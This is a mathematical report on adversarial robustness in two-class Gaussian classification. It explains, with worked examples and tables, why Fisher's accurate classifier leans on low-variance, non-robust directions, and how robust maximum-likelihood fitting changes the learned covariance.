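# Gaussian classification with unequal variances, and why accurate classifiers rely on non-robust directions

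## Two Gaussian classes and a bounded adversary

Gaussian classification is the task of deciding which of two bell-shaped clouds of data a new point belongs to. Statisticians call it discriminant analysis, and when the two clouds have the same shape, the best rule compares a weighted sum of the point's coordinates to a threshold. Machine-learning researchers have since added an adversary who may shift each point by a small amount before the classifier labels it. The resulting model is simple enough to solve exactly, and researchers use it to study why such shifts cause much larger systems to fail.

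An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered so slightly that a person barely notices, but that an otherwise accurate neural network mislabels. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites experiments in which image classifiers were far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

### The data

Each data point has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x, a list of d numbers. Given y, the input follows a Gaussian distribution N(yμ, Σ), so the two classes have means μ and −μ and share the covariance matrix Σ. The difference between the class means is 2μ. Only its direction matters here, so we can use μ instead.

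This set-up appears in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) and in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, traced its use in adversarial settings to a 2018 paper by Schmidt and colleagues, who assumed that the data vary equally in every direction. For this report, the model becomes interesting when the variances differ between directions.

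The matrix Σ describes how the points of a class scatter around their mean. For any unit vector u, the variance of the class along u is uᵀΣu. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the scatter is uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The cloud of points is shaped like an ellipsoid whose axes point along the eigenvectors, with lengths proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues differ, the covariance is anisotropic. The condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, measures how stretched the cloud is, and equals 1 when the cloud is round.

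In a stretched cloud, ordinary distance is a poor guide to how unusual a point is. A step of length 1 along a wide axis may stay well inside the cloud, while the same step along a narrow axis leaves it altogether. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring in units of the data's own spread:

distance(a, b) = √((a − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − b)).

The Mahalanobis distance between the two class means is 2√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ). When the means differ along an eigenvector of Σ, this is the number of standard deviations between them. Dan and colleagues treat the distance as the problem's signal-to-noise ratio because it alone determines the lowest error any classifier can achieve without an adversary. That error is Φ(−√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

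### Linear classifiers and their gradients

A linear classifier with weight vector w predicts the sign of w·x = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. Its decision boundary is the flat surface where w·x = 0, which passes through the origin, halfway between the class means. Multiplying w by a positive constant doesn't change the predictions, so only the direction of w matters.

The rule has no constant term because the two classes are equally common. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) shows that for class frequencies π₊ and π₋, the best robust rule has an offset of ln(π₊/π₋)/2, which is zero when the frequencies are equal.

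One way to get w from data, used by Ilyas and colleagues, is maximum likelihood. We choose the μ and Σ under which the observed sample has the highest probability density, then give each new point the label under which its own density is higher. Both classes have the same Σ, so the terms quadratic in x cancel when we compare the two densities, and the label is the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. This rule is the standard classifier, also known as Fisher's linear discriminant, and no other rule makes fewer errors on unperturbed inputs.

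A classifier's input gradient is the list of rates at which its output changes as each coordinate of the input x changes. For the linear function w·x, the gradient is w at every point, so it shows exactly what the weights are. A deep network's input gradient varies with the input, and for an image classifier you can display it as a picture with one value per pixel.

### What the adversary may do

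The adversary knows the classifier and the true label, and may add a perturbation δ to the input. The size of δ in a stated norm can be at most ε, the perturbation budget. The two most common norms in the literature are ℓ2, the Euclidean length √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and ℓ∞, the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. On an image, the adversary can change every pixel by up to ε under an ℓ∞ budget, but under an ℓ2 budget it must choose between changing a few pixels a lot and changing many pixels slightly.

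A classifier's robust error is the proportion of points it misclassifies under at least one perturbation within the budget ε. Its clean error is the ordinary misclassification rate, which is the robust error at ε = 0.

The robust error of a linear rule depends on how far a perturbation δ can shift w·x. Adding δ to x changes w·x by w·δ. For a budget of 1, the largest possible value of w·δ is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, so for a budget of ε it is ε‖w‖*.

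Under an ℓ2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives w·δ ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points along w, so the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the adversary moves every coordinate by the full ε, up where wᵢ is positive and down where it is negative. The total change is ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), so the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm. An ℓ∞ adversary is therefore effective against a rule that spreads small weights over many coordinates, because the small shifts add up.

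### The two error formulas

Take a point with label y and consider its margin, y(w·x). The margin is positive when the prediction is right, and the rule errs otherwise. Whichever class the point comes from, yx follows N(μ, Σ), so the margin is a single normal variable with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the probability that it falls to zero or below:

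clean error = Φ( −w·μ / √(wᵀΣw) ).

The adversary wants the margin as low as possible, and the most that any permitted perturbation can take off it is ε‖w‖*. This amount does not depend on x. The margin after the attack is therefore still normal with variance wᵀΣw, and only its mean has dropped, to w·μ − ε‖w‖*. Repeating the last step gives

robust error = Φ( −(w·μ − ε‖w‖*) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

Bhagoji and colleagues derive this formula for a general norm and state it in terms of accuracy, while Dan and colleagues state it in terms of error. The most recent paper to use it, Kumano's *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), gives a short proof for the ℓ2 case and writes the budget as ε√d.

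Against a linear rule, the adversary can add one fixed perturbation to every point of one class and its negative to every point of the other. This shifts the two classes toward each other without changing their shape. Once ε‖w‖* exceeds w·μ, the class means have crossed in the direction w, and the rule does worse than chance. If the budget is at least as large as μ in the adversary's norm, the adversary can shift both class means to the origin. The two distributions then coincide, and no classifier, linear or not, beats chance. Kumano therefore assumes a budget smaller than the length of μ.

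Adversarial training is the usual defence. Ordinary training minimises a loss, a smooth penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions, averaged over the training inputs. Adversarial training first replaces each input with the version inside the budget that has the highest loss, then minimises the average of those losses. For a linear classifier, the argument above gives this worst version in closed form. For a deep network, finding it requires a search with repeated gradient steps at every stage of training, which takes a lot of computation.

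Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Kumano trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to separate pairs of image classes from Tiny ImageNet, with the adversary altering a compressed representation of each image. Compared with standard training, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 77.4% to 67.0%. Results varied by several points between runs, less than either difference.

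### A two-coordinate example

As a two-dimensional example, let μ = (2, 0.2) and Σ = diag(1, 0.01), so the eigenvectors of Σ are the coordinate axes. The wide coordinate has mean ±2 and standard deviation 1. The narrow coordinate has mean ±0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, both ten times smaller. The condition number of Σ, the ratio of the two variances, is 100.

In each coordinate the class mean lies two standard deviations from zero, so the two coordinates are equally informative. The best classifier that uses only one of them, wide or narrow, has clean error Φ(−2), about 2.3%. The best classifier that uses both has clean error Φ(−√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)) = Φ(−√8) ≈ Φ(−2.83), about 0.23%.

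The robust-error formula separates the two coordinates. For a rule with a single nonzero weight the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of w are equal, so these figures hold for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversaries alike:

| Budget ε | Robust error, wide coordinate only | Robust error, narrow coordinate only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 50.0% |
| 0.3 | 4.5% | 84.1% |

A budget of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation in the wide coordinate and two standard deviations in the narrow one, which is enough to cancel the narrow coordinate's class signal completely. At that budget the narrow coordinate is a non-robust direction, meaning that it helps clean accuracy but a permitted perturbation can remove its class signal. Ilyas and colleagues define useful but non-robust features in nearly the same way, as quantities that correlate with the label until an adversary perturbs the input.

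The choice of attack norm matters when a rule uses both coordinates. With equal weights, w = (1, 1), the clean error is 1.4%. The ℓ2 norm of w is about 1.41 and its ℓ1 norm is 2, so at ε = 0.2 the robust error is 2.8% under an ℓ2 attack and 3.7% under an ℓ∞ attack.

### When the two distances disagree

The example contains two notions of distance. The Mahalanobis distance reflects how the data vary and settles how well the classes separate. The adversary's norm is a choice that people make, usually as a stand-in for what a person would fail to notice. Suppose for a moment that the two agreed, and the adversary's budget limited the Mahalanobis length of δ. The dual norm of w would then be √(wᵀΣw), the very quantity in the denominator of the error formulas, and the robust error would simplify to

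Φ( −( w·μ/√(wᵀΣw) − ε ) ).

When the adversary's norm matches the one that Σ defines, the budget subtracts the same constant from every rule's score. The w with the lowest clean error then also has the lowest robust error at every budget, so there is no tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Bhagoji and colleagues give this as a special case. They find that when the two norms differ, the best classifier generally changes with the budget, so accuracy does trade off against robustness, and some features that help clean accuracy are non-robust.

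An example by Dan and colleagues shows how much damage a mismatch can do. The covariance Σ is the identity, and the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d. In the first problem, the mean is 6/√d in every coordinate. In the second, it is 6 in a single coordinate and zero elsewhere. Both means lie at distance 6 from the origin, so without an adversary both problems have an error of about one in a billion. In the first problem, the adversary can erase the mean entirely, so no classifier can do better than guessing. In the second, a rule that uses only the nonzero coordinate has robust error Φ(−(6 − 6/√d)), which is still below one in a hundred million at d = 10,000.

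Here the data vary equally in every direction, so the mismatch between the data's natural distance and the adversary's distance comes from the adversary's norm. In the two-coordinate example, the mismatch comes from the data, and an ordinary ℓ2 adversary is enough to expose it. Standard training aims only to reduce clean error, which depends on μ and Σ but not on the adversary's norm. Which directions does an accurate classifier use when the two distances disagree?

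## Why the standard classifier leans on low-variance directions

The most accurate classifier uses every direction in which the class means differ. For a given difference, it puts the most weight on the directions in which the data vary least. Both facts follow from comparing how probable a point is under each class.

### Deriving Fisher's rule

When the classes are equally common, a classifier makes the fewest mistakes if it gives each point the label under which that point is more probable. The density of a Gaussian with mean m and covariance Σ is proportional to exp(−½(x − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)). The constant in front depends only on Σ, which the two classes share, so it drops out of the ratio of their densities. The logarithm of that ratio is

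ln( p(x | y = +1) / p(x | y = −1) ) = ½(x + μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x + μ) − ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ).

Both products on the right contain xᵀΣ⁻¹x and μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, which cancel, leaving cross terms that add up to 2x·Σ⁻¹μ. The label +1 is more probable exactly when this sum is positive, so the best weight vector is w = Σ⁻¹μ.

Now let μᵢ be the component of μ along the i-th eigenvector of Σ, and σᵢ² the variance along it. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each component by its own variance, so

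wᵢ = μᵢ / σᵢ².

The weight μᵢ/σᵢ² on xᵢ divides by σᵢ twice. Rescaling each coordinate to zᵢ = xᵢ/σᵢ gives it variance 1 and class means ±μᵢ/σᵢ. For data with equal variances, the best rule is the sign of x·μ, as Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derive in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*. The right weight on zᵢ is therefore μᵢ/σᵢ, the number of standard deviations between the class mean and zero. This first division by σᵢ accounts for how reliable the coordinate is. The second comes from converting zᵢ back to xᵢ and is only a change of units.

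Both divisions are correct for data drawn from the two Gaussians. In the two-coordinate example, the log ratio is 4x₁ + 40x₂. Raising the narrow coordinate x₂ by 0.1 multiplies the odds of the label +1 by e⁴, about 55, while raising the wide coordinate x₁ by 0.1 multiplies them by only about 1.5. The difference is justified because 0.1 is one standard deviation in the narrow coordinate but a tenth of one in the wide coordinate.

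A perturbed point doesn't come from either Gaussian, though. An adversary's shift of 0.1 has the same ℓ2 norm in either coordinate, but it covers far more standard deviations in the narrow one. In the standardised units zᵢ, the ball of permitted ℓ2 perturbations becomes an ellipsoid with half-axes ε/σᵢ, which is longest in the direction where the data vary least.

### The standard classifier under attack

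In the example, Fisher's rule gives w = (2/1, 0.2/0.01) = (2, 20). The narrow coordinate's class mean is ten times smaller than the wide coordinate's, but its weight is ten times larger. Dividing by the variances therefore increases the narrow coordinate's relative weight by a factor of 100, which is the condition number of the covariance matrix.

The mean margin is w·μ = 4 + 4 = 8, half of it from each coordinate. The variance of the margin is wᵀΣw = 4 + 4 = 8, so the clean error is Φ(−8/√8), about 0.23%. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can lower the margin by 0.5 × √404 ≈ 10.05, which exceeds the mean margin. The robust error is then Φ(2.05/2.83), about 77%. The worst perturbation points along w, so it lies almost entirely in the narrow coordinate, which accounts for 99% of the lost margin.

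For comparison, the rule w = μ = (2, 0.2) has a boundary perpendicular to the line joining the class means. It ignores the variances, so it makes little use of the narrow coordinate. This shows what happens without the amplification, though the rule isn't the best one at any particular budget.

| ℓ2 budget ε | Robust error, standard classifier (2, 20) | Robust error, w = μ = (2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
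| 0 | 0.23% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 8.0% | 3.4% |
| 0.3 | 24.3% | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 76.6% | 6.5% |

The standard classifier has a lower error than the safer rule up to an adversarial budget of about 0.13, beyond which its error rises steeply. The safer rule's clean error is more than nine times that of the standard classifier.

### When uneven variances do no harm

Suppose μ lies in a single eigenspace of Σ, so the class means differ only in directions that share one variance σ². Then Σ⁻¹μ = μ/σ², which is parallel to μ whatever the other variances are. For example, keep Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and change the mean to μ = (2, 0). The condition number is still 100, but the low-variance coordinate has no class signal and gets zero weight. The clean error is 2.3%, and the robust error at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is 6.7%, the lowest of any rule. So anisotropy alone doesn't make the standard classifier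 vulnerable. The amplification requires class signal in at least two directions with different variances.

Kumano proved a version of this for trained linear transformers, which use a simplified form of attention and learn each new classification task from labelled examples in their input. The tasks are two-class Gaussian problems that share μ and Σ up to a rotation. Let r be the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ in whose eigenspaces μ has a nonzero component. With enough layers and unlimited data, an ordinarily trained model reaches the lowest possible ℓ2 robust error if r = 1. If r is 2 or more, the model's robust error stays a fixed amount above that minimum at every positive budget. More data can't close the gap, because training already finds the most accurate rule, which is not the most robust one. In a simulation with 100 dimensions and r = 10, a ten-layer model stayed far from the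 minimum after ordinary training and essentially reached it after adversarial training.

Having r = 1 doesn't guarantee a low robust error. With μ = (0, 0.2) and the same Σ, the standard classifier is again parallel to μ, but no classifier can do better than guessing against an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, the length of μ, so the vulnerability comes from the data.

High-dimensional data can be extremely anisotropic without harming robustness. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) analyses two-class Gaussian data whose inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface in a much larger space, with no variance off the surface. Under the paper's conditions, the share of points that the most accurate classifier gets right but an adversary can flip goes to zero. This depends on how strongly the map from the underlying coordinates to the full input stretches each direction, because an adversary can cancel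 the class signal in a direction that is stretched too little.

Under an ℓ∞ attack, the condition for a harmless covariance is different. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* proves that, for a diagonal Σ, the standard classifier is also the best robust one exactly when all the nonzero components of μ have the same magnitude and that magnitude is at least ε, regardless of the variances. Take μ = (1, 1) with Σ = diag(1, 0.01). The standard classifier is w = (1, 100), which puts 100 times as much weight on the narrow coordinate. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 it errs on fewer than one point in a million, while the rule w = μ errs on 16%. Low variance is an advantage here even under attack, because the class mean in the narrow coordinate is twice the budget. A narrow direction becomes a liability when its class mean is also small relative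 to the budget, as in the running example, where it is 0.2.

### Goh's decomposition

A single formula can score any linear direction for both signal and fragility. It builds on definitions from Ilyas and colleagues, who call any function of the input a feature and scale it to have mean zero and variance one. A feature's usefulness is its average product with the label, E[y f(x)]. Its robust usefulness is the same average after an adversary applies the worst permitted perturbation to each input.

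*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) works this out for linear features f(x) = a·x/‖a‖_Σ. Here ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of a·x over the whole data set, so Goh's Σ is E[xxᵀ] over both classes. In the two-class Gaussian model, it equals the within-class covariance plus μμᵀ.

As with the margin of a linear classifier, the adversary can lower y f(x) by the same amount at every point, here ε‖a‖*/‖a‖_Σ. Subtracting this from the average gives

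robust usefulness = E[y f(x)] − ε ‖a‖* / ‖a‖_Σ.

In the second term, ‖a‖* is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change a·x, and ‖a‖_Σ is how much a·x typically varies between data points. Their ratio compares the change an adversary can cause with the variation already in the data.

For the two-coordinate example and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Direction a | Usefulness | ‖a‖₂ / ‖a‖_Σ | Robust usefulness |
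|---|---|---|---|
| Wide coordinate, (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Narrow coordinate, (0, 1) | 0.89 | 4.47 | −1.34 |
| Standard classifier, (2, 20) | 0.94 | 2.37 | −0.24 |
| Class-mean difference, (2, 0.2) | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The two coordinates are equally useful, but the adversary's perturbation is ten times larger relative to the data's scale in the narrow one. The standard classifier uses the most useful direction in the table, but its robust usefulness is negative, so under attack its output points toward the wrong label on average.

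Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, use a similar pair of measures on blocks of coordinates, with one variance per block. Their set-up differs slightly from the one here because their inputs form a single Gaussian cloud, which a noisy linear rule divides into two classes. They find that when all coordinates form one block, every form of adversarial training reaches the same performance given plenty of data. With several blocks, the form of training matters, and the directions fall into two groups according to whether defending against the attack reduces accuracy.

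Goh's formula scores a direction but doesn't explain why a classifier would choose it. Goh showed this by mixing a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one to get a direction that counts as useful and non-robust. In the harmless case μ = (2, 0), for example, the mixture a = (1, 10) still has a usefulness of 0.82, but its robust usefulness at a budget of 0.5 is about −1.2. Its clean error is 7.9%, against 2.3% for the wide coordinate alone, so tilting toward the narrow coordinate only makes the classifier worse. Fisher's rule with known μ and Σ never tilts this way, although a classifier fitted to limited data may. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but hold that their experiments rule them out as the explanation for images. Goh also plotted usefulness against robustness for photographs of trucks and frogs, and found no single direction that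 was both useful and fragile.

### Many weak coordinates

A similar conclusion follows from an earlier, widely cited model without unequal variances. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), each input has one strong coordinate and d weak ones. The strong coordinate x₁ equals the label y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each weak coordinate is an independent Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is on the order of 1/√d.

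With d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, each weak coordinate on its own predicts the label correctly only about 51% of the time. Their average has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary with budget 2η can shift every weak coordinate against the label by 2η = 0.06, which is only 6% of a coordinate's standard deviation. The average then has mean −ηy, and its sign matches the label less than 1% of the time.

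Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ (here δ is an error rate, not a perturbation) has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against this adversary. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

The bound comes from an attack on points whose strong coordinate is right. The adversary shifts their weak coordinates to look like those of the other class, which gives them exactly the same distribution as clean points of the other class whose strong coordinate is wrong. A very accurate classifier must get most of those clean points right by following the weak coordinates over the strong one, so it mislabels most of the attacked points. Clean points with a misleading strong coordinate make up a share 1 − p of the data, so the classifier errs on at most a fraction δ/(1 − p) of them. It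 therefore labels at most the same fraction of the attacked points correctly. The attacked points come from the share p of the data whose strong coordinate is right, and multiplying this share by that fraction gives the bound, pδ/(1 − p).

The bound doesn't depend on the amount of data or on how the classifier was trained, but ordinary training is still a bad choice when robustness matters. For η of at least 4/√d and p up to 0.975, Tsipras and colleagues show that ordinary training gives a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives it an accuracy of p, with or without an attack, for every attack budget below 1.

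In both models, the standard classifier picks a direction a with a large value of Goh's ratio ‖a‖*/‖a‖_Σ, meaning that the adversary can shift the classifier's score a lot compared with how much the score varies across the data. In the two-coordinate example, the denominator is small because the data barely vary along the narrow coordinate. In the weak-coordinates model, the numerator is large. The ℓ1 norm of d equal weights grows in proportion to d, while the standard deviation of the weighted sum grows only like √d because the independent noise in the coordinates partly cancels.

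The vulnerability in the weak-coordinates model therefore depends on the attack norm. The vector of weak class means has ℓ2 length η√d = 3, so an ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 0.5 raises the averaging rule's error only from 0.13% to 0.62%. A classifier that relies on the narrow coordinate fails under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gives weight even to features that correlate weakly with the label. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated features produced a robust classifier, and adding more features raised accuracy but reduced robustness. This remedy would fail in the two-coordinate example, because the narrow coordinate correlates with the label exactly as strongly as the wide one.

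The models also differ in how robustness changes the direction of the weights. All the weak coordinates have the same variance, so Fisher's rule on them is parallel to the class-mean difference. With the strong coordinate included, p = 0.95 and η = 3/√d, the most accurate linear rule makes an angle of about 9° with that difference. Adversarial training at a budget of 2η drops the weak coordinates and leaves only x₁, which is at about 73° to the difference. In this model, adversarial training therefore turns the input gradient away from the class-mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, the standard classifier is at 79° to the difference, while the rule w = μ, which is far more robust at a budget of 0.5, is parallel to it.

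## Robust maximum likelihood in the model of Ilyas and colleagues

Fisher's rule comes from a maximum-likelihood fit, so one way to make it robust is to let an adversary perturb the samples during the fit, an approach Ilyas and colleagues analysed. The learner still looks for the mean μ and covariance Σ that make the data most probable, but for each candidate pair the adversary first moves every sample, by at most ε in ℓ2 norm, to where the candidate Gaussian has the lowest density. The pair with the highest likelihood after these moves is the robust maximum-likelihood fit. As in the standard fit, the classifier is the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ.

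The learner's loss on a point x of class +1 is its negative log-density,

ℓ(x) = ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) + ½ ln det Σ + constant.

The first term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance from x to the class mean. The second stops the learner from making the Gaussian arbitrarily wide.

Since yx follows N(μ, Σ) for both classes, it is enough to study one Gaussian. Rotating the axes onto the eigenvectors of Σ makes the covariance diagonal and leaves ℓ2 lengths unchanged. The results below apply only to ℓ2 attacks, because the shifts permitted by an ℓ∞ budget form a cube, which the rotation would generally tilt relative to the new axes.

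### The shift that lowers likelihood most

Let v = x − μ. A shift δ affects only the Mahalanobis term, so the adversary maximises ½(v + δ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(v + δ) subject to ‖δ‖₂ = ε. At the maximum, the gradient of this expression must be parallel to δ, which is the direction in which the constraint tightens fastest. With λ as the constant of proportionality,

Σ⁻¹(v + δ) = λδ.

Multiplying both sides by Σ and collecting the terms in δ gives (λΣ − I)δ = v, so

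δ = (λΣ − I)⁻¹(x − μ).

A smaller budget means a larger λ. Along the i-th eigenvector, the shift is vᵢ/(λσᵢ² − 1). Several values of λ can produce a shift of the right length, but the one that maximises the loss is larger than 1/σᵢ² for every i. All the denominators are then positive, so the adversary pushes the point away from its class mean in every direction. The denominator is smallest where the variance is smallest, so a point that is equally unusual in all directions moves mostly in the low-variance ones.

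In the two-coordinate example, the point x = (2.5, 0.25) of class +1 lies half a standard deviation above the class mean in both coordinates. With a budget of 0.1, λ is about 150 and the adversary shifts the point by about (0.003, 0.1). This lowers the point's density under its own class by a factor of about e, but it also multiplies the odds of the correct label by about 55, because the shift is upward, away from the decision boundary.

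The likelihood adversary pushes points outward on all sides of the mean, which stretches the cloud and leaves its centre in place. An adversary that wanted a wrong label would instead shift the whole cloud toward the other class. The difference grows with the budget. At ε = 0.5, the label adversary raises the standard classifier's error to 77%, while the likelihood adversary raises it to only about 47% because it pushes half of each class farther into its own side of the decision boundary.

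### Theorem 1: the cost of unequal variances

The first theorem gives the amount by which the adversary can increase the loss of the standard fit, which has the true μ and Σ. To simplify the algebra, Ilyas and colleagues replace the budget with a penalty on the size of the shift, weighted by C, so the adversary moves each point until moving it further would add more to the penalty than to the loss. The derivation is the same as before with C in place of λ, so the shift is (CΣ − I)⁻¹v.

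This attack multiplies a point's deviation along the i-th eigenvector by 1 + 1/(Cσᵢ² − 1). The squared deviation, measured in units of the variance, averages 1 before the attack and the square of that factor afterwards. Adding up the d directions and subtracting the original total gives Theorem 1:

loss increase = tr[ (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d.

Each direction's contribution is a convex, decreasing function of its variance, so for a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when all the variances are equal.

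At C = 200, the attack on Σ = diag(1, 0.01) barely changes the wide coordinate but doubles every deviation in the narrow one. The squared deviations, divided by their variances, average 1.01 and 4, so the loss increases by 1.01 + 4 − 2 = 3.01. With two equal variances of 0.505, which have the same total, the loss increases by only 0.04.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the shape, because the two adversaries don't move the points equally far. Under the same penalty, the adversary moves points by a root-mean-square distance of about 0.1 in the stretched cloud and about 0.01 in the round one. If the round cloud's adversary also moves points by 0.1, the increase there is 0.42, so the stretched cloud is still about seven times worse, rather than seventy-five. For a fixed total variance, equal variances are also the best choice when the adversary has a fixed budget instead of a fixed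 penalty. This is because the adversary can always divide its budget evenly among the directions, which does at least as much damage to a stretched cloud as the best attack does to a round one.

The condition that the total variance is fixed also matters. Two variances of 0.01 form a round cloud, yet at C = 200 the increase is 6, twice that of the stretched cloud. Small variances make the fit fragile, and unequal variances are worse only because, for a given total, some of them must be small.

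The theorem's statement needs three corrections, none of which changes the conclusion. First, the printed penalty on the adversary is C times the length of δ, but the derivation works only if it is C times the squared length. The loss grows with the squared length, so under the printed penalty the adversary could gain without limit by moving points ever farther. Second, the theorem allows C to equal 1/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, but the formula then divides by zero, so C must be strictly larger. The size of the increase in loss depends heavily on C. In the example 1/σ_min is 100, and at C = 101 the narrow coordinate alone adds about 10,200 by the printed formula. Third, the proof drops the factor ½ in the log-likelihood, so the true increase is half the printed one, 1.5 instead of 3.01.

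A more serious limitation is that the formula does not include μ. It measures how easily a small shift makes a point look untypical of its class, which depends on the mismatch between the Mahalanobis and ℓ2 distances. Ilyas and colleagues interpret the theorem as showing that vulnerability comes from this mismatch. But with μ = (2, 0), the loss increase is still 3.01, even though the standard classifier is also the most robust rule against ℓ2 attacks.

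The missing μ also matters for the paper's overall argument. *Discussion and Author Responses*, by the same team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), distinguishes classifiers that are merely sensitive to a feature that doesn't help on new data from classifiers that rely on one that does. The team's experiments on images support the second explanation, that classifiers rely on useful features. Theorem 1 gives the same number whether the narrow coordinate is useless, as with μ = (2, 0), or as informative as the wide one, as with μ = (2, 0.2). Connecting the theorem to useful features requires adding the class means back in through the error formulas.

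### Theorem 2: what the robust learner fits

In the second theorem, the learner responds to the attack. With a strict budget for each point, λ differs from point to point, which makes the learner's problem hard to solve exactly. Ilyas and colleagues therefore relax the budget so that only the root-mean-square length of the shifts has to equal ε. The adversary chooses a single diagonal matrix M and moves each point from x to x + M(x − μ).

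A cloud stretched in this way is still Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ(I + M)². The learner's best reply is to fit exactly that Gaussian, so it learns the true mean and a covariance Σ_r = Σ(I + M)². The adversary's best reply to Σ_r is the shift derived above, so M = (λΣ_r − I)⁻¹. Both equations hold at the solution.

Let s be the true variance along one eigenvector and r the learned one. Then r = s(λr/(λr − 1))², or (λr − 1)² = λ²sr. This is a quadratic equation in r, and only its larger root satisfies λr > 1. In matrix form, that root is the covariance in Theorem 2:

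Σ_r = ½Σ + I/λ + √( Σ/λ + ¼Σ² ).

To justify combining the two best replies, Ilyas and colleagues use Danskin's theorem, a result about problems in which one side minimises what the other maximises. It lets the learner take the gradient of its worst-case loss at the adversary's best attack, as if that attack were fixed. Adversarial training does this at each step, so they conclude that adversarial training on the likelihood finds the same Σ_r. Adversarial training of a classifier usually uses a classification loss instead, which the theorem doesn't cover.

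The formula adds between 1/λ and 2/λ to every variance. This is close to adding the same constant to all of them, which statisticians call ridge regularisation and often use to stabilise a covariance estimate. The addition barely changes a large variance but can make a small one many times larger.

Taking the square root of r gives a simpler expression in terms of standard deviations:

√r = ½( √s + √(s + 4/λ) ).

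In this form, the budget ε is the Euclidean distance between the true and learned vectors of standard deviations. In the two-coordinate example, a budget of 0.5 gives 1/λ ≈ 0.25. The wide standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.21 and the narrow one from 0.1 to 0.55. The squares of these increases, 0.21 and 0.45, add up to 0.25, the square of the budget. The learned variances are 1.46 and 0.31, about 1.5 and 31 times their true values.

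The next table shows the fit at other budgets. The last two columns give the errors of the resulting classifier, the sign of x·Σ_r⁻¹μ. The robust error is the error when an adversary may move each point by at most ε to make the classifier mislabel it.

| Budget ε | 1/λ | Learned variances | Condition number | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 0.01 | 100 | 0.23% | 0.23% |
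| 0.1 | 0.019 | 1.04, 0.039 | 26 | 0.72% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.056 | 1.11, 0.086 | 13 | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.46, 0.31 | 4.8 | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 0.81 | 2.33, 0.90 | 2.6 | 2.0% | 15.4% |

The robust fit at a budget of 0.5 puts about half as much weight on the narrow coordinate as on the wide one, while the standard classifier puts ten times as much on the narrow one. The robust fit's clean error is almost eight times higher than the standard classifier's, but its robust error is 6.2% instead of 77%. A third theorem by Ilyas and colleagues, on the angle between the input gradient and the class-mean difference, also relies on the falling condition number.

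### The same estimator in statistics

A year earlier, Nguyen, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation*, solved an equivalent problem for a different purpose, which was to estimate Σ⁻¹ reliably from a small number of samples. Their method picks the estimate with the lowest worst-case loss over all Gaussians within a certain Wasserstein distance of the one that fits the sample. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it plays the same role as the average budget. When the covariance is diagonal, setting the derivatives of their objective to zero gives the same equation, (λr − 1)² = λ²sr.

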